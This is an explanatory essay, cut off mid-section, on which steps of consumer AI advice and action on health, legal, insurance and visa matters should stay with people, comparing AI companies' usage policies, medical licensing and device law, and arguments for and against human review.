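# What consumer AI advisors should leave to people: final decisions on health, legal rights, visas, insurance claims and refunds

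## What an AI advisor does and when a decision becomes final

A consumer AI advisor is an AI service that answers a person's questions about their own case, or acts on that case. Many people use a general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, to ask about a blood test or a landlord's letter. Others use a smaller firm's app, built on one of those companies' models, for a single job such as filling in visa forms. The chatbot on an insurer's or airline's website also counts because it deals with an individual customer's case, although it acts on the company's behalf.

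When OpenAI released GPT-5, it presented ChatGPT as a place to bring health questions, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*. ChatGPT will also draft a contract for anyone who asks, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported.

For most of their history, these services produced text and left people to act on it, but that is changing. Claude took on longer and more independent work over the past year, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and OpenAI's *Terms & policies* now include separate terms for a feature called ChatGPT Wallet. An advisor with access to a browser or an email account can send the letter it writes. So someone has to decide which steps an AI may complete alone and which should be left to a person.

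### Five steps in one insurance case

Take a woman whose doctor has ordered a scan and whose insurer refuses to pay for it. She turns to an AI advisor.

She starts with general information that any other policyholder could use. The AI explains what policies like hers cover, what insurers mean by "medically necessary" and how an appeal works.

Next she uploads the refusal letter and her doctor's notes and asks whether she should appeal. The AI then gives tailored advice, which is a recommendation about what a particular person should do given her facts. It might recommend appealing on the ground that the insurer overlooked an earlier X-ray, or it might recommend against appealing.

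She decides to appeal, and the AI writes the letter. The letter is a draft, meaning an AI output that has no effect until a person approves it.

The AI then logs in to the insurer's website, attaches the letter and submits it. In another case, this step could be a payment or a cancellation. With any of these, the AI has acted outside the conversation.

Finally, the insurer either pays or makes an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, reduces or delays what the consumer asked for. The decision may come from a person at the insurer or from another AI.

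Some of these steps are easier to tell apart than others. It is clear when a letter has been sent, but general information can easily become tailored advice. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, an explanation of a law or a treatment counts as general information as long as nobody applies it to the individual's circumstances. That distinction is sensible but hard to maintain in a chat. Once a user has shared a refusal letter, telling them that insurers often reverse refusals of this kind is in effect advice to appeal, even if it is phrased as a general statement.

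An AI also makes decisions when it drafts a letter. If it bases the letter on the overlooked X-ray and leaves out the insurer's late reply, it has chosen the woman's argument for her. She can correct what the draft says, but she is unlikely to notice the missing argument.

### When a step is final

To finalise is to take the step after which a person relies on the advice, a document is in its recipient's hands or a decision binds someone, with no further human check. Four questions test for it. Whom does the step bind? What does it change outside the conversation? Can anyone undo it? Who answers for it if it is wrong? For the woman with the unpaid scan, the answers look roughly like this:

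| Step | Whom it binds | What it changes | Can anyone undo it? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Nobody | What she knows | Yes, by checking elsewhere | Mostly she does |
| Tailored advice | Nobody, until she acts on it | What she does or leaves undone | Yes, until a deadline passes | Mostly she does, unless a professional gave it |
| Draft | Nobody | Nothing yet | Yes, by editing | Whoever approves it |
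| Submission | Her, to what the letter states | The insurer now has an appeal to rule on | In part: she may be able to correct or withdraw it | She does, since it went out in her name |
| Insurer's decision | Her and the insurer | Whether the insurer pays for the scan | Perhaps, by a further appeal and with delay | The insurer |

By most of these measures, submission is the obvious place for a human check, because the insurer can hold her to what the letter states and a bad appeal may use up one of the few she has. Tailored advice is more treacherous because it can make the refusal final without anyone sending or approving anything. If the AI tells her that she would lose and she believes it, she may let the time for appealing run out. Someone at the insurer would at least have read a poor letter, but nobody else reviews advice to do nothing, and a safeguard that applies only at submission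 will never catch it.

Whether a step can be undone also depends on when someone takes it. A person who sends a weak appeal a month before the deadline may be able to replace it, but probably can't if they send it on the last permitted day. Because the same action can be final in one case and not in the other, a list of task types will never perfectly separate final steps from harmless ones.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, require users to evaluate an output before using it. Users rely on outputs at their own risk and may not treat them as a substitute for professional advice. As far as the law allows, OpenAI caps its total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the preceding twelve months, which can be a small fraction of the price of a medical scan.

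A client whose lawyer makes a mistake is better placed than a consumer who acts alone on an AI's advice. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that a malpractice claim requires some kind of contract to give advice, and that OpenAI's disclaimers make such a claim harder to bring. In most cases, therefore, the consumer will bear the loss from an AI's mistake.

### Who takes the last step, and for whom the AI works

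The last step may belong to a licensed professional or to the consumer, and each is better placed to judge different things. A licensed professional, such as a doctor or a lawyer, is authorised by law to give a kind of advice and answers to a regulator for it. A lawyer is more likely than the woman to see that the appeal cites the wrong clause. But only she can say whether the scan is worth several weeks of argument, or whether she minds the insurer reading all her medical notes. She needs no licence to decide those things, and a lawyer would overstep by deciding them for her.

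A rule that only requires "a human in the loop" doesn't specify which human. If a user asks an AI to write an appeal letter because she can't judge such letters herself, her approval makes the appeal hers but does little to make it correct. A lawyer's approval is better evidence that the letter is sound, but she may have gone to the AI to avoid a lawyer's fee. How much any check is worth depends on what the reviewer sees and how much time they have.

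The AI, too, may work for either side. The woman's advisor helps her get the scan paid for, while the insurer can run its own AI that reads her appeal, compares it with the policy and proposes a ruling. If each AI could complete its task alone, hers would send the letter and the insurer's would refuse her claim. She can ignore the advisor she chose, but she did not choose the insurer's AI, and its ruling takes effect whether or not she finds it persuasive. That is a reason to require a stricter human check on the institution's side, at least when the decision goes against her.

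### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write the line into their rules

The companies that make the models have put versions of this line into their usage policies, which are private rules that customers must follow to use their products. Anthropic lists warnings, limits on use and loss of access as sanctions, and OpenAI also warns that customers may lose access. Neither policy provides for consumers harmed by a careless app. But the policies apply to every business that builds an advisor on these models, in countries with very different laws.

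OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, set two limits that bear on the scan case. First, customers may not build or offer AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional is suitably involved, and they may not state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials. Second, customers may not automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, such as insurance, legal, medical and migration matters, without human review. This covers decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights or safety, their access to essential services or other "consequential interests".

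The rule on advice is older than this wording. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *API usage policy*, a developer whose app played an "expert longevity doctor" asked whether a professional had to review the app's messages. The developer quoted a rule that forbade tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, under a heading about activities that might harm the safety, wellbeing or rights "of others".

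OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective 29 October 2025, reduced this to a ban on the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and dropped the words about harm to others. Many ChatGPT users concluded that the chatbot would stop answering medical and legal questions, and some lawyers celebrated. Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied on X on 3 November 2025 that this was "not a new change to our terms" and that "model behavior remains unchanged", as Tom's Guide reported.

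Singhal was right that the rule was not new, though its wording was. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* likewise told readers that people could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice. But OpenAI forbade using ChatGPT to provide tailored advice without a professional, while ChatGPT went on giving such advice to people who had no professional. The two are compatible only if the rule governs what customers do with the model and not what the model answers.

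The law firm Baker Donelson interpreted the revision less favourably, as an attempt to limit liability. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Oliver Roberts of the law firm Holtzman Vogel agreed that the revision shifted responsibility but doubted that it would work as a legal defence. He expected it to hurt people who represent themselves in court, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice regardless of the terms.

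The current wording removes most of the ambiguity. OpenAI's changelog has no entry between 29 October 2025 and 21 October 2026, so the change came with the update published on 21 October 2026, which took effect a month later. The policy used to ban the "provision" of licensed advice and now bans building or offering tools that provide it to "others". A woman who asks ChatGPT about her own scan is not building or offering a tool, so the ban does not apply to her, but it does apply to the developer of the longevity app. OpenAI also offers others a tool that gives tailored advice, but the policy binds OpenAI's customers. Local law determines whether a given piece of advice "requires a license", and for legal advice the answer varies between American states.

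The rule on automation changed in the opposite direction. The 2025 text covered only "high-stakes decisions" in a fixed list of areas, while the 2026 text also covers submissions and "other steps" and lists the areas only as examples. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), a summary for customers, describes these changes as having "clarified" its requirements for high-stakes uses, but they go further than that. Under the 2025 text, a customer could have argued that submitting an insurance appeal was not a decision. That argument no longer works because the 2026 text covers submissions.

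A person handling her own case may therefore ask ChatGPT whether to appeal and act on the answer without consulting anyone, but she may not have an agent write the appeal and send it before a human has read it. The text does not require that reader to hold a licence or to be someone other than her, so reading it herself appears to be enough.

One clause in OpenAI's consumer terms seems to conflict with this by forbidding the use of output relating to a person for insurance, legal, medical or other important decisions about that person. Taken literally, it would stop the woman from using ChatGPT to decide about her own scan. OpenAI invites health questions, so it probably doesn't intend that. The clause makes more sense as a rule against making such decisions about other people.

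Anthropic revised its policy in the same month, effective 12 November 2026, and the revised policy requires more. It covers what Anthropic calls high-risk AI recommendations in eleven areas. A qualified person with authority to change such a recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it or before anyone uses it to implement a decision. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying activity, and remains responsible for the result. The individual must also be told that AI was involved.

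In three of the eleven areas, legal, medical and finance, Anthropic is concerned with advice to an individual. The other eight, among them insurance, credit, public benefits and immigration status, are about institutions ruling on people. Applied to the scan, the policy gives a different answer at almost every step:

- Explaining the refusal letter needs no review, provided that a qualified person made the refusal and the AI adds no new recommendation of its own.
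- Telling the woman whether to appeal probably does need review, because the legal area includes advice on what to do in a specific legal matter. The appeal letter probably does too, since the same area includes preparing legal documents for someone to sign or file.
- Sending a letter that she has already decided to send needs none. Anthropic exempts carrying out a decision that a person has made.
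- The insurer's ruling needs review if it goes against her, even in part. Where the law permits, an AI may pay a claim, or approve care that a clinician has ordered, with no human review, but a reduced payment or an approval with conditions does not qualify.

Anthropic's policy is hard to apply to a person who asks Claude about her own case. The policy covers individual users as well as businesses, and its listed exclusions include none for such a person. But in a chat she sees the advice as soon as it appears, so no qualified person can have reviewed it first. Either many ordinary conversations break the policy, or the duty falls only on people who pass Claude's advice on to somebody else. The disclosure rule supports the second reading, because requiring a user to tell herself that she had consulted an AI would make no sense. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) also supports it, explaining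 that the requirements applied to "consumer-facing" outputs and not to dealings between businesses, wording that fits a firm serving customers. But Anthropic has not stated this as plainly as OpenAI now has.

Writing for German product teams in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Cornelißen (2026) reports Anthropic's position that the duties are the same as before and only the list of areas has become more precise. Cornelißen cautions that once the text states a duty expressly, a client or a firm's own lawyers can hold the firm to it. Anthropic also makes whoever builds or deploys an agent responsible for what it does through browsers and connected systems, so a firm cannot excuse a wrongly filed appeal by saying that the agent sent it unprompted.

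Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified on 17 December, has the narrowest rule. It requires human supervision of automated decisions in high-risk domains, such as healthcare, legal matters and insurance, when the decisions have "a material detrimental impact on individual rights". The policy has no limit on licensed advice like OpenAI's, but it forbids misleading claims of expertise in health, finance, government services or law when the aim is to deceive. An insurer that let Google's model refuse the scan unsupervised would break the rule. An app that advised the woman and sent her appeal would probably not, since neither act is a decision against her. "Supervision" is also looser than "review", so someone who watches a dashboard of refusals might claim to be supervising them.

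None of the three companies mentions refunds. A shop's chatbot that refuses a refund for a pair of shoes seems to fall outside their rules, unless the sum is large enough to count as a "consequential interest" under OpenAI's.

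## Why the final decision is left to a person, and the objections

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all call for human involvement when the stakes are high. Four arguments can support such a rule: some errors do irreversible harm, someone has to be answerable for a decision, a person subject to a decision should be able to put their case to someone who can change it, and the company running the AI may profit from one outcome. Which argument is used matters because each applies to different decisions and requires different people to do the checking. Doctors debated much of this publicly in 2026, and most of what they said also applies to law, visas and insurance.

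### Some harm cannot be undone

Human and AI advisers both make mistakes. A company can correct some of them later, for instance by paying a refund it wrongly refused. But no payment can undo the harm from a missed heart attack, and a court might not extend a missed deadline because an AI got the date wrong. Checking for errors like these is useful only before a decision takes effect, so a person should do it then.

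That conclusion also assumes that the person prevents more harm than they add. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), treats this as obvious. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he said that "physicians have to be in the loop" and doubted that anyone in an emergency room with chest pain would want a chatbot's language model to treat them.

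If the premise holds, the argument applies to prescriptions, court filings close to a deadline, and visa forms whose answers the applicant can't take back. It doesn't apply to most refunds or to any draft that someone still has time to correct. It also doesn't strictly require a person, since a second AI that caught the same errors would do as well.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, thinks the premise is false or soon will be. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argued that for cognitive tasks such as diagnosis, AI alone is "likely to be better than physician-only or physician-AI hybrid care". Once AI is consistently better than the person checking it, they expect that person's corrections to make the results worse.

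Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors but also overrules 4% of its correct answers. The reviewer removes 6 errors and adds 3.6, so the check helps. Now suppose the AI improves and is wrong in only 5 cases. The same reviewer removes 3 errors and adds 3.8. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

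e × c > (1 − e) × w

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer overrules. As e falls, a reviewer who doesn't improve along with the AI eventually does more harm than good.

The formula counts all errors equally, but some do far more harm than others. If the 3 errors that the reviewer catches would have killed someone, and the 3.8 that the reviewer adds each lead to an unnecessary blood test, the check is well worth having. The severity of the errors therefore matters as much as their number, and comparisons of average accuracy give little information about severity.

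In a reply that the physician Robert Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler defended their view partly with a study of 461 real patient visits (Wachter, *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, 2026). The physicians in the study had access to the AI's treatment recommendations and still made worse ones, but they may not have read the AI's. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also accepts that AI alone can beat people who have the same AI in tests of complex medical reasoning, but cautions that these tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

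The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to have a person check the AI's decisions today, but a poor basis for requiring that check permanently. In any field where the AI's worst errors become rarer than the reviewer's, the same risk will be a reason to leave the reviewer out.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also compare a doctor in the loop to a human driver whose car has automatic safety features. They say such cars still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. But a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and in medicine and law someone often still has to decide what the goal is.

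### Someone has to answer for the decision

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). Good doctors often depart from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation".

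The argument for leaving these decisions to a person has three premises. The first is that whoever makes such a decision should answer for it. The second is that people choose more carefully when they expect to answer for the choice, and Parsons and Rodman contrast a clinician in that position with "a system with nothing to lose". The third is that an AI has no licence, savings or reputation at risk. The conclusion is that someone who does have these things at risk should decide.

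Consumer advocates and the American Medical Association (AMA) say much the same. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, told Utah's AI office that "no software application holds a medical license" and complained that AI health companies try to avoid the liability that clinicians bear. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) lists accountability among the things patients will still need from physicians, even as individual tasks change.

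The argument covers work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It applies much less to decisions that people without a licence make today. For example, a shop assistant who refuses a refund has no licence to lose and no malpractice insurance, and if the refusal was wrong, the shop owes the money.

The example of the shop also suggests an objection. Employers have long paid for their employees' mistakes, and a legislature could make a company pay for its AI's mistakes without anyone's signature. There are already detailed proposals:

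- Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, considered licensing AI as states license clinicians. Under their scheme, which Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable while the licence is restricted or the task is high-risk. Developers become liable as the AI gains autonomy, and a regulator can suspend or revoke the licence.
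- Alon Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel would have the AI sit the American medical licensing exams and score at or above the median of recent human candidates. It would then work under supervision before getting a licence for a defined range of tasks, renewable every year or two. Bergman told Penn LDI that the institution deploying the AI "carries real responsibility".
- The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, licenses the company that runs the AI and requires it to carry the equivalent of malpractice insurance.

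The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician, and its page on the subject is titled *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

The objection is right about compensation, because an injured patient needs a defendant who can pay, and an insured company is at least as good as an insured doctor. But these are mostly proposals. Today, when no human signs, the loss often stays with the consumer. OpenAI's terms cap what it will pay, and Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, disclaims liability in its terms of service (Mello 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*). A court might refuse to enforce such a disclaimer after a serious injury, but a patient would have to sue to find out. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick 2026), an interview with the most prominent advocate of autonomous medical AI, lists malpractice responsibility among the matters that remain underdeveloped.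 The Cicero Institute's bill would limit damages for non-economic harm, such as pain, against companies in its two-year trial period, when the least is known about the safety of their systems.

Parsons and Rodman want the person making the decision to be careful, as well as compensation for patients, and they say this works only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision". A doctor who signs two hundred AI outputs in an afternoon gives injured patients someone to sue but hardly makes the outputs any safer. Public Citizen calls this "rubber-stamp approval" and asks medical boards to require records of when clinicians override the AI. Without such records, a company can use the doctor's signature to shift the blame for a decision the doctor never really made.

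### A person should be able to put their case

No set of rules anticipates everyone's circumstances. An insurer may require six weeks of physiotherapy before it pays for a scan, and a patient may have a good reason for missing two of them. An institution that makes binding decisions about people should therefore listen when they explain circumstances its rules don't cover. This only helps if the listener can change the decision, and an AI that applies the institution's rules usually has no authority to make exceptions. So the patient should be able to reach a person who has that authority.

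This argument applies to adverse decisions by institutions, such as a refused visa or a rejected claim. It doesn't apply to approvals, which consumers don't need to contest, or to the consumer's own AI advisor, which doesn't decide the case. It also doesn't require a person to make the first decision. An AI could issue the refusal if the consumer could easily have the case passed to a person (escalation) and waiting for that person did no lasting harm.

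The idea has support on both sides of the dispute over medical AI. AMA delegates have adopted policies under which AI should not be an "autonomous decision-maker" in patient care or in insurance coverage. The Cicero Institute, which wants states to license fully autonomous medical AI, would still preserve patients' right to human review.

A sceptic could reply that the authority to reverse a refusal matters more than being human. A right to speak to a human does little good if that human is a call-centre worker reading from a script who can't change the decision. A company could let its AI reverse refusals, and the AI might be the better listener. Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a test in which expert physicians judged how well Google's medical AI, AMIE, drew out patients' complaints. The experts rated AMIE favourably 97% of the time, against 50% for human physicians. The patients were played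 by actors and were seeking help, not contesting a refusal, but the point about authority doesn't depend on this test.

An AI is less likely than a person to give an appeal a fresh look. If the model that refused a claim also reviews the appeal under the same instructions, it will probably repeat any mistake it made. A different model might not, but its instructions would still come from the company that benefits from the refusal.

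### The company may profit from one outcome

An insurer saves money when it refuses a claim, and a shop saves money when it refuses a refund. A company that sells prescriptions earns money when its AI approves one. The consumer can't see the company's instructions to the AI, and changing them affects every case at once. A manager who wants a hundred employees to be less generous has to persuade them. A person without that financial interest should therefore make the decision, or at least be able to overturn it.

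Unlike the right to put one's case, this argument also applies to some favourable decisions. A patient who gets the drug she asked for has nothing to appeal against, even if the drug is wrong for her. The argument is weak when the consumer pays the advisor a flat fee and the company earns the same whatever she does.

Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend AI prescription renewals, writing, "We must not allow AI or other financial motivations to override this obligation", according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, replied that the company was taking part "in the process as designed", with physicians overseeing every prescription in the first phase.

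But people have financial interests too. Some doctors bill by the visit, many lawyers bill by the hour, and an insurer's human reviewer works for the insurer. The people arguing about AI also have financial interests. The AMA represents doctors, whose work is at stake, while Emanuel and Baker-Butler wrote with the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and with Neal Khosla, who runs Curai Health (Advisory Board, 2026).

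Replacing the AI with a human therefore does little about the profit motive unless that human is independent. Other remedies may work better. The Cicero Institute's bill forbids companies to steer patients for financial gain and requires an interface free of commercial content. An AI is also easier to audit than an employee's motives, because an auditor can read its instructions and rerun old cases if the company keeps the records and someone outside it may inspect them.

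### Many people have no professional to ask

All four arguments compare an AI with a careful professional, but many consumers don't have a professional to ask. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which Congress created to fund legal aid, surveyed about 5,000 adults for *The Justice Gap Report* (2022). Of the low-income Americans who had not sought legal help for at least one problem, 46% gave cost as a reason. Of all low-income Americans surveyed, 53% doubted that they could find a lawyer they could afford. LSC reports that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. It also reports that the organisations it funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask, or nearly two million applicants according to its budget request for 2027.

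Medical care is easier to get, but slow. New patients in 15 large American metropolitan areas waited an average of 31 days for an appointment in 2025, up from 26 in 2022 and 21 in 2004, according to AMN Healthcare, a staffing firm with an interest in drawing attention to shortages. AAFP's *Appointment wait times in family medicine up 16% since 2009* reported an average wait of 23.5 days for a physical with a family doctor.

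Waiting for a professional can also do irreversible harm, so a rule that requires one may cause the injuries it was meant to prevent. The Cicero Institute says delay "is a choice to maintain these harms". Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians work faster can't close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. In his view, only AI that handles some care with little or no supervision adds real capacity.

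This is a strong objection to any rule that would stop an AI from giving tailored advice or drafting a letter for someone who can't get help elsewhere. It doesn't show that the advice is good, and filing quickly doesn't help a tenant who loses her home because the filing was bad. The objection also does little to justify institutions letting AI make decisions. An insurer can hire people to read claims, so a shortage of lawyers is no reason to let an AI refuse claims that no person has read.

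### Adults may decide about their own affairs

Adults may generally turn down treatment, represent themselves in court and fill in their own visa forms. If they may do these things without advice, it seems odd to require a professional's approval before they do them with an AI's advice.

The Cicero Institute's bill comes close to writing this view into law. Under the bill, an AI needs no licence to offer options to a patient who then decides how to proceed, if the condition is chronic or not critical. For critical or time-sensitive conditions, the company behind the AI needs a licence even to advise. The exception makes sense, because a patient in an emergency has no time to check what the AI tells her or to ask anyone else.

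Respecting a user's choice still leaves the final decision to a human, the user herself. It means that her approval can be enough without a professional's, but only if she can judge what she is approving. Her consent doesn't cover other people, such as a child whose visa depends on her application, and it doesn't apply to an insurer's AI.

### Where the case for a person is strongest

Taken together, the arguments make the strongest case for a human in three situations, and each calls for a different kind of person.

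If the harm would be irreversible, someone who is good at catching serious errors has to check the step before it takes effect. If an institution decides against a consumer, she needs a person with the authority to reverse the decision and, ideally, no stake in the refusal. The shortage of professionals and the freedom to decide for oneself are both weak objections to that requirement. If the consumer can't judge the AI's output, her own approval is a weak safeguard and a licensed professional's is a better one, though the shortage of professionals is also most harmful in these cases.

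If none of these conditions holds, there is little reason to make anyone wait for a human. An AI can explain a policy or refund a late parcel on its own. The cases are hardest when the harm is irreversible and the consumer can't judge the advice or find a professional to judge it, such as when an AI tells someone with chest pain to wait until morning.

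## Diagnosis and treatment: general information and individual medical advice

Some people ask a chatbot about their health to decide whether they need a doctor. In a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 32% of adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, *CARE-Bench*, 2026). The paper also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night.

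Suppose one of these people is a 23-year-old man with type 1 diabetes. He is very thirsty, keeps needing the toilet and feels sick, though he can keep down sips of water. He has the results of a blood test on his phone, and he asks an AI three questions:

- What does a low bicarbonate level mean?
- Mine is 18. What does that mean for me?
- Can I skip the emergency department and see my doctor in a day or two?

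In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, the health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on an invented patient with diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). His body doesn't have enough insulin, so it burns fat for fuel. Acids build up in his blood, and he could die without treatment.

A textbook can explain what bicarbonate is, but answering his other two questions would mean giving him tailored advice. Medical licensing and medical-device laws both affect who may give such advice.

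### What a medical licence reserves

American states license doctors and forbid anyone else to practise medicine. California's Business and Professions Code, for instance, makes it an offence to diagnose, treat or prescribe for another person's physical or mental condition without a licence. The code exempts family remedies and help in an emergency, so a mother breaks no law by telling her son to rest and drink water.

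Explaining bicarbonate in general terms is not a diagnosis. Telling the man that his reading, together with his thirst and nausea, points to DKA is very close to one, and telling him to stay at home is a decision about his treatment. A medical board would have good grounds to act against an unlicensed person who sold him those two answers.

It is less clear whether the same words count as practising medicine when software produces them. Lawmakers wrote these statutes with human practitioners in mind, and a company can argue that it supplies a tool and leaves the decision to the user. Prescribing raises less doubt because a pharmacy won't dispense the drug without a valid prescription. An AI can't prescribe just by answering a question, and Utah had to make special arrangements before an AI could renew prescriptions there.

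### When software counts as a medical device

Federal law regulates the product rather than the practitioner. A medical device includes any product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require evidence about a device before it goes on sale. The FDA judges intended use first by what the maker claims the product is for.

Congress has excluded from the definition software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. It has also excluded decision support for health professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. It has made no similar exclusion for software that gives the same recommendations to patients.

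The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions on 6 January 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in artificial intelligence, but Gonzalez and Newberger noted in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that neither document specifically mentions AI. The decision-support guidance still covers only tools for professionals, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA has therefore updated its position without saying how it applies to consumer chatbots.

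The FDA says in its decision-support guidance that a professional may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation when the decision is time-critical. This suggests that a sick patient without clinical training is also unlikely to be able to check the software's reasoning in a hurry.

FDA's wellness guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), is more specific, though it isn't binding. It covers products such as a watch that estimates blood pressure for fitness purposes, but not if they refer to specific diseases or prompt the user to take a specific clinical action. A covered product may tell a user with unusual readings that seeing a professional could be helpful, as long as it names no disease, doesn't call the reading abnormal and recommends no treatment. This is the only medical suggestion the policy expressly allows these products to make, and it has no similar allowance for telling users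 they don't need to see a professional.

A product outside the wellness policy may still escape regulation. In an older policy on device software, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce its requirements for symptom questionnaires that recommend a type of health facility. The maker of a general chatbot can also say that the chatbot isn't meant for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues counter that such products work as "de facto triage tools" for the millions who consult them, whatever the disclaimers. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, and where. The researchers suggest that consumer health AI may need a safety evaluation before it goes on sale, as many medical devices do.

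The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could do. Software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. If the decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in class III, the strictest. Unlike the American rule, the European one has no exemption for professional tools, so a hospital's software and a patient's app face the same test. Read literally, it could put an app sold for deciding who needs emergency care in class III. But European law also relies on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so a general chatbot can stay outside the regulation for much the same reason as in the United States.

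### State laws aimed at chatbots

Some states have passed new laws on AI instead of relying on older ones. California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids AI products from using wording that implies a licensed health professional is providing the advice. It applies to advertising and to what the AI tells users, and the state's licensing boards can enforce it. The law would bar a chatbot from introducing itself as "Dr" to the man with diabetes, but one that claimed no credentials could answer all three of his questions, including the one about skipping the emergency department, without breaking it.

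Illinois went further, but only for mental health. Under a law passed in August 2025, nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let an AI make independent therapeutic decisions or talk to clients therapeutically, presumably because nobody can review its replies before the client reads them. An AI may propose a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so people could dispute whether it covers a general chatbot that a distressed person confides in. Two months before Illinois passed its law, Nevada banned companies from presenting AI as a provider of mental health care.

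Laws about how an AI presents itself protect people only if knowing that no doctor is involved makes them more careful. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 invented chatbot answers, some with disclaimers. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. For one inaccurate answer about chest pain, 27% of participants agreed that the advice was accurate and another 31% were neutral. The researchers judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's review, and asked what people intended to do rather than observing what they did. Even so, the results give little reason to think that a disclaimer like "I am not a doctor" is enough.

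### Why "you can wait" is a final decision

Depending on what the AI tells him, its answer to the question about the emergency department can be final, just as advice not to appeal an insurer's refusal can be. This is true even though the question looks as harmless as the others and answering it doesn't send a letter, make a payment or alter a medical record.

If the AI tells the man to go, a nurse will assess him when he arrives, and a doctor can send him home if the AI was wrong. If it tells him he can wait two days and he believes it, the AI has made the decision the nurse would have made. Nobody examines him while the acids build up, and he can't get the lost time back.

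An AI can safely send people towards care on its own, but it shouldn't make the final decision that someone with a possible emergency can stay away. A ban on all tailored medical advice would therefore be broader than necessary. Interpreting a patient's bicarbonate level falls between these two cases. "This could be serious, and a doctor should see it tonight" leaves the matter open, while "a little low, but nothing to worry about" implies that he doesn't need to go to the emergency department, even if he hasn't asked.

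An AI could satisfy this rule by sending everyone to the emergency department, but it would then be useless. Unnecessary visits can be expensive for patients, and Hua and colleagues cite research linking crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes. A patient far from a hospital may also have nobody but the AI to ask.

A phone call to a nurse can reduce the harm from an automated tool's mistake. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's urgent-care line. The two chatbots sent all five emergency cases to hospital. The NHS checker missed one, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can blind, but it recommended a call with an NHS nurse, who could still have caught it, so the mistake was less dangerous than the checker's score suggests. Five cases are far too few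 to rank the systems.

### How well the models judge urgency

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 30 scenarios, each written once with only symptoms and history and once with findings such as blood results added. They ran each version 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct answers.

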